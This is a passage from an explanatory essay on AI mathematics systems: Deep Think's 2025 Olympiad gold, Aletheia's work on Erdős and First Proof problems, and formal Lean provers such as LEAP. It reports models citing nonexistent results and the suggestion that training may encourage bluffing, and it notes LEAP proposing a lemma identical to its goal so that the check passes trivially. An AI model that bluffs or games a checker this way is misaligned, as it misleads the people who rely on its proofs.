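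In posts collected in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that the IMO had invited the company about two months earlier to a version of the contest in Lean. He said OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and that nobody offered it a natural-language option. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, quoted someone involved in the process who expected the IMO would have included OpenAI if the company had asked.

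The two sides also disagreed about timing. Samin wrote that the companies working with the IMO had agreed to wait until 28 July. Brown replied that an IMO board member had asked OpenAI only to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did. Hassabis said that Google had received permission to publish on 21 July.

According to a note under Google's announcement, the IMO confirmed only that Deep Think's answers were complete and correct. Its review did not extend to "our system, processes, or underlying model", although Marcus and Davis wrote that the IMO supervised the run. The public therefore has to take each company's word for the conditions under which its model worked.

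The Fields medallist Terence Tao argued in the same collection of posts that those conditions matter a great deal. He imagined an Olympiad team whose six students work on each problem together, with the leader submitting only their best solution. Students who might not reliably win bronze under normal rules could then reach gold. Parallel reasoning gives a model a similar advantage. Tao stressed that his warning was not about any one company. Luong was right that only Google had an official score, but OpenAI also had good evidence that its proofs were correct.

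### How general was the reasoning?

Google's hints and collected solutions raised suspicions that the company had prepared Deep Think narrowly for the Olympiad. Vinay Ramasesh, a DeepMind researcher, responded that a Deep Think system without access to IMO problems or contest-specific instructions could reach the same score, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*. If so, the hints were not essential. His statement concerns the same six problems, so it does not show that the ability extends beyond mathematics.

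Marcus and Davis pointed out that two researchers, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, had got the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the same five problems by leading it through a multi-step procedure. Huang and Yang included specific hints on two of the problems, so this was not a clean replication, but it does suggest that much of the ability was already present in a general model.

Epoch AI's evaluation is the most detailed outside check, but it tested the public version of Deep Think. Google measured that version's score on the 2025 problems at 61%, enough for bronze. Luong told Lam that Google, unlike OpenAI, had already released its model to the public, but Google had released only this weaker version, which was still unreleased on 21 July.

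The public model did best where knowledge and calculation mattered most. It scored 29% on the main tiers of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult problems with short answers, and 10% on the hardest tier, both records at the time. Two professional mathematicians found it a helpful research assistant. One of them, Paata Ivanisvili, warned that its references needed checking, because in six of his eight cases it cited work that did not exist or did not contain the claimed result.

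It did worse on problems that needed a new idea or an intricate proof. Besides the snail puzzle, Epoch AI gave it Problem 6 from 2024, which asks for the smallest number *c* that satisfies a certain condition. The answer is 2, but the model answered 1 in nine of ten attempts. In the other, it found an example showing that *c* must be at least 2, but then invented a result instead of proving that 2 was enough. Both problems were public before the model's knowledge cutoff, so it may have trained on them.

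These failures are weaker evidence against the model that took part in the Olympiad, which scored almost twice as much as the public version on the altered 2024 problems. But they cast some doubt on Luong's description of Deep Think to Lam as "a creative student" whose new methods surprised even its developers. Epoch AI found some support for this description in geometry, where the model relied more on ideas than on long calculations, but little elsewhere.

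Deep Think also made a mistake on a primary-school problem. It had to work out how many trucks, each able to carry 2,000 pounds, are needed to move 80 flagstones of 75 pounds each in one trip. It answered three, which is the total weight of 6,000 pounds divided by 2,000. But each truck can hold only 26 whole stones, so three trucks can carry 78 and the job needs a fourth. One mistake is weak evidence of a model's average performance, but it does show that a high score on Olympiad problems does not guarantee reliability on much easier ones.

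### Perfect scores in 2026

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced perfect scores on that year's Olympiad problems, according to Digital Journal's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). They appear to have used different methods.

Huawei took part at the IMO's invitation. A press release on the portal China.com, *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming Huawei's score of 42 points. The technology reporter Zhong Junbo described the system in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (2026) as an agent built for the contest, not a general model. It can translate problems into a formal representation and use tools for symbolic calculation and geometric drawing, which human contestants do not have. This design is closer to the 2024 systems than to Deep Think.

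In *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, Chen (2026) reports that Xiaohongshu's entry, dots-note-3.0, is the lightest of a family of three models, and that the company said it would release the model openly. Chen mentions Google only for its 2025 score, and it is unclear whether Google entered again in 2026.

The Olympiad already could not separate the leading systems in 2025, when models from Google, OpenAI and the start-up Harmonic all solved the same five problems. Some systems now score a perfect 42, so it cannot measure further improvement. It can still test whether a smaller or cheaper model reaches the same standard, and its problems are still new each year, which is what Luong valued about them. But a specialised agent with symbolic tools can now get full marks, so a perfect score is not by itself evidence of general reasoning.

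## Aletheia in 2026: from contest problems to research

After the 2025 gold medal, several mathematicians doubted that contest success would carry over to research. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London pointed out that a student who does well at the Olympiad is not necessarily ready for research, and he thought it was an open question whether AI systems would be. Ken Ono of the University of Virginia objected that such tests do not match what theoretical mathematicians do. Luong was more optimistic and expected AI to collaborate with mathematicians very soon.

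Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave reasons for caution in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted. Contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt suspected that AI would struggle with long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He did not think an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was clearly on the horizon, though he acknowledged that some obstacles might soon be overcome. The proof arrived sixteen months later, from a laboratory other than Luong's.

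### How Aletheia works

Luong's team built Aletheia to move from contests to research, and he was one of the project's three leads. Aletheia runs on Gemini Deep Think and works in ordinary language throughout. A generator writes a candidate proof and a verifier looks for flaws. If the verifier finds only small mistakes, a reviser corrects them and the verifier checks the result. If it finds a critical flaw, the generator starts again. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a proof or the system reaches a preset limit.

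All three parts use Gemini, so it is not obvious why the verifier would catch mistakes that the generator missed. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found that the model caught more of its own errors when it read the finished proof without the reasoning that led to it. They suggest that training may encourage bluffing, or that a long trail of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

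Aletheia also searches the web, because research proofs depend on published results that a model may remember badly.

On the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, Aletheia scored 93% without tools, and 95% with a newer Gemini model in February 2026. The Olympiad version of Deep Think had scored 65.7%. The team also tested on FutureMath Basic, a harder internal set of PhD-level exercises. Deep Think's score rose to about 38% as the team gave it more compute per question, and Aletheia reached about 46% with less compute.

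In *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, Luong and Mirrokni (2026) wrote that the "scaling law" seen on Olympiad problems continues to hold at PhD level. The term is generous, because the benchmark is private and the curve is uneven. Deep Think's score reached 30% early, then fell before climbing again. The overall trend is upward, but Feng and colleagues concluded that more computing would not be enough for research, because mistakes and hallucinations still spoiled the longer arguments.

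### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia on all 700 that the site then listed as open. It returned 212 answers as potentially correct, and mathematicians could clearly grade 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid proofs, but they relied on a misreading that often made the question trivial. The remaining 13 correctly answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

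Nine of those 13 were not new. For five problems, Aletheia had found an existing solution in the literature. For four more, it produced its own proof, but somebody else had already published one. The other four results were new, though two settled only part of a problem. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) had earlier counted five in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult. A 1981 paper already contained an answer to one in an offhand remark, and its authors seem not to have noticed that they had solved an Erdős problem.

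Some of the 700 problems may be beyond everyone, so four out of 700 is not a success rate in the usual sense. The 137 flawed answers are a better measure of Aletheia's reliability, because its own verifier had accepted them.

The strongest new result was on Problem 1051, which concerns the sum 1/(*a*₁*a*₂) + 1/(*a*₂*a*₃) + …, where the *a*'s are whole numbers that grow extremely fast. Aletheia proved that such a sum is never a ratio of two whole numbers. Mathematicians then worked with Aletheia and Deep Think to generalise the result in a research paper.

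Another of the 13, Problem 397, is nearly identical to a question in a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. The researchers checked Aletheia's logs and found no sign that it had looked up the solutions it rediscovered, but they could not rule out that it had absorbed them in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

### First Proof

First Proof, a set of ten problems from mathematicians' unpublished work, provided a cleaner test in February 2026. Most of the problems were lemmas, intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem. The organisers released the problems on 5 February and their own proofs just over a week later, but did not grade any entries. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the first round as an informal experiment that helped the organisers design a proper benchmark.

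Luong's team therefore arranged its own grading by academic mathematicians, some of whom had ties to Google. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) reported in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that Aletheia solved six of the ten problems. Nobody helped Aletheia with the mathematics, and the team sent Aletheia's answers to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline.

The team used its own expertise to choose the best six answers from two versions of Aletheia. Each version answered the same six problems and returned nothing for the other four. One version got four right and the other got five, including Problem 8, on which the experts split five to two. The experts agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether a passage that lacked detail needed more than minor revision.

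Problem 7 had once been an open question in a book. Only one of Aletheia's two versions solved it, and that solution differed enough from the human one for the team to write it up separately. The other version assumed that if a symmetry swaps all the points of a space in pairs, then a number called the Euler characteristic must be even, much as a finite group of dancers must be even in number if everyone has a partner. But the proof did not justify the finiteness assumption it needed.

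OpenAI said an internal model had produced six solutions that were likely correct, and five held up. The company acknowledged some human guidance, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### How much carried over from contests?

Feng and colleagues proposed a two-part scale for describing AI's mathematical results. One part records who did the work: mainly humans (H), humans and AI together (C), or essentially AI alone (A). The other records how much the result matters, whoever found it.

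| Level | Meaning | Their results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty, suitable for an Olympiad or a PhD exercise | Three Erdős problems (A) |
| 1 | New, but too slight for a research paper | Erdős Problem 1051 (A) |
| 2 | Publishable in a reputable journal | One paper (A), two papers (C), two papers (H) |
| 3 | Major advance, fit for one of the top five journals | None |
| 4 | Landmark of a generation | None |

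On this scale, three of the four new Erdős results were at Olympiad level. They show that contest skill can be useful on open problems, but not that Aletheia had moved far beyond that skill.

The paper at level A2 is better evidence. It calculates certain constants in arithmetic geometry, called eigenweights, for several infinite families. The Olympiad version of Deep Think had already solved a special case, with a proof that the mathematicians preferred to their own. Aletheia then found the general answer using a method they did not know from another field. Aletheia produced the mathematics, while humans posed the questions and wrote the final paper.

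The team also tested how much of this work Deep Think could do without Aletheia's loop. With the same underlying model and about twice the computing, it solved 8 of the 13 Erdős problems. It reproduced the AI's contribution to three of the five papers but failed on the eigenweights. The comparison favours Aletheia, because the team chose problems that Aletheia had already solved. Even so, it suggests that much of the ability carried over from the contest system and that the separate checking helped.

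Buzzard and Ono were still right that success in contests does not guarantee success in research. Feng and colleagues wrote that successes were rare and that Aletheia made no progress on most of the research problems they tried. Its proofs were short and elementary by research standards, and relied on clever manipulation or wide knowledge more often than on what mathematicians would call creativity.

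### Does this help against hallucination?

Luong told NUS that if AI can solve hard problems "without hallucinating facts", it may also help people find a way to fight hallucination in general. Aletheia does not yet meet that condition.

| Test | Share answered | Wrong or inadequate answers |
|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench, advanced | 29 of 30 | About 4% |
| FutureMath Basic | Under 60% | Under 18% |
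| First Proof, two versions | 12 of 20 | 3 of 12 |
| Erdős problems | 212 of 700 | 137 of 200, plus 50 misread questions |

The rows don't show a fair trend, because the problems differ and the Erdős study used a weaker model. Also, not every flawed proof is a hallucination. But the team reports that invented or misquoted results remain common. Without web access, a model based a proof about knots on a theorem from a paper that does not exist. After the team trained the model to search, it rarely made up papers, but it still cited real ones for results they did not contain. One answer attributed a "classical result" to a 1976 paper by János Galambos that does not include it. These errors are harder to catch because the reader has to open the paper.

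Aletheia's most useful feature is that it often returns no answer. The team thinks many researchers would accept fewer solutions in exchange for fewer wrong ones, and the same trade would make sense in medicine or law. The separate verifier could also be useful in other fields. But a verifier can check a proof by following the argument, while checking a claim about a drug's side effects requires outside evidence. Aletheia still has trouble with outside sources, so its success with proofs gives only limited support to Luong's hope.

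### Longer proofs and tired referees

Luong gave his fullest recent account of the limits in a May 2026 interview for the Nature article *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026). Models could then write proofs of three or four pages at most. Luong said that Google's internal models already did better and might soon reach ten pages. "One hundred is not within their capabilities right now," he added, though he saw improvement. Errors accumulate over a long proof, so a hundred-page proof is much more than ten times as hard as a ten-page one.

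Luong also thought that longer proofs would have both benefits and drawbacks. Castelvecchi explains that referees already struggle to check human-written papers, and that AI-generated ones are adding to the load. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of First Proof's organisers, told him that AI can produce convincing text in which a mistake takes a long time to find. The faulty answer to Problem 7 contains such a mistake, which *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes as highly concealed and difficult even for GPT-5.4 to refute precisely.

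### "Only a handful of problems you can formalize"

Formal proof would reduce the referees' work, since Lean can check a proof of any length. But Luong told Castelvecchi that "there's only a handful of problems you can formalize" and that the rest need natural language.

The evidence at the time partly supported him. Nearly all the First Proof entries were in prose, and people had verified only one in Lean. In March, Feng and colleagues had written that on most research frontiers, nobody could yet even state the questions of interest in a formal system. Someone has to define a field's concepts in Lean before anyone can state a theorem about them, and for many fields nobody has done this.

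But "a handful" was already too low. AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system, solved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted, or under 3%. It combines a general language model with a specialised one that proves steps in Lean. It could attempt these problems only because their statements already existed in formal language. Its successes came mainly in areas where Lean's library is well developed, such as combinatorics and number theory.

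A month after the interview, Luong co-authored a paper that further weakened his own remark. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) used an ordinary Gemini model with no special training for Lean. LEAP first tries to prove a statement directly by writing an argument in prose and translating it into Lean. If that fails, it splits the statement into smaller lemmas. Lean checks that the lemmas would be enough to prove the statement, and LEAP then works on each lemma in the same way. It stores the lemmas it proves so it can reuse them.

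Lean cannot check whether the split is helpful. In one test without a second model to review the plan, LEAP kept proposing a lemma identical to a statement it was already trying to prove. Lean accepted this, because any statement follows from itself.

LEAP solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates. The Gemini model it uses solved none when it had to write each proof in one go, even with 128 attempts per problem. LEAP also solved all nine of AlphaProof Nexus's Erdős problems, though by then the researchers knew that a formal proof of each could be found. It also proved one part of a Donald Knuth puzzle, for which the prose argument runs to roughly 20 pages, in more than 5,000 lines of Lean. Humans supplied the original argument, but the example shows how formal checking helps with long proofs, since a mistake in one lemma cannot go unnoticed and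 invalidate the rest.

Prose proofs still scored higher than Lean proofs on Olympiad problems. LEAP solved 17 of the 30 advanced problems (56.7%) in a Lean version of IMO-ProofBench, while Aletheia scored 95% in prose. The scores are not strictly comparable, because a prose proof can earn partial credit. LEAP solved every algebra and number theory problem but only one of the eight in geometry, the subject in which AlphaGeometry had excelled using its own specialised language.

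Other researchers were formalising AI's existing prose proofs. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports complete Lean proofs of seven theorems from two AI-assisted papers, including Aletheia's result on Problem 1051.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. A machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with the company's model Claude, according to the news digest AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*.

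The two proofs show that formal checking can now be used on some of the most important problems in mathematics, but neither came from Google, so they are not evidence for Aletheia in particular. If Luong meant that much of mathematics still lacks the definitions it needs in Lean, his remark was fairly accurate in May 2026. But it was out of date within months as a guide to how soon formal proof would matter at the frontier. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the autumn results.

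### A shared Fields Medal

Luong also told Castelvecchi that he hopes AI and mathematicians can "jointly win a Fields Medal", perhaps by 2030. The International Mathematical Union awards the medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, every four years to mathematicians under 40. After 2026, the next awards are in 2030.

In March this looked ambitious, because Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result close to the standard of a top-five journal. The Riemann proof is far above that standard, so the harder question may now be who deserves the credit. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and its president, Martin Bridson, has said the prize rules predate AI. As of early December, the institute had not decided who should receive the money, AIAIAI.FYI reported. A Fields Medal committee would face the same difficulty.

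### Physics, medicine and what a proof cannot settle

Luong's largest hopes are for fields outside mathematics. He told Lam that AI with advanced reasoning can discover new physics theories and new medicines, and told NUS that he hopes it can help cure cancer within five to ten years.

Luong and Mirrokni describe early work in other sciences, in which experts used Deep Think on 18 research problems. One was a 2015 conjecture about data streams, which held that copying an arriving item is always worth less than moving the original. Deep Think disproved it with a three-item counterexample that anyone can check by hand.

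Another problem concerned cosmic strings, hypothetical defects in the structure of space. Deep Think found a neat formula for the gravitational radiation they would give off. The formula can be right even if cosmic strings do not exist. Better reasoning is valuable for working out what a theory predicts, but physicists need observations to find out whether the strings exist and whether the prediction is true.

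Medicine depends even more on experiments. AI may suggest a promising molecule or a better trial design, but researchers still have to give the drug to patients and see what happens. Aletheia's record provides no evidence of how often its suggestions would work when tested on patients, so the five-to-ten-year hope for cancer rests more on optimism about science than on results in mathematics.

The risks Luong names are closer to everyday life. He told Lam that students who rely on AI too much "may lose critical thinking", though creative ones could use it to find ideas they would have missed. He also has some concerns about humanoid robots, because they are physical machines and not just algorithms, but he leans towards optimism. A system that writes perfect proofs could leave students better or worse at reasoning, and researchers could find out which by testing them without it.
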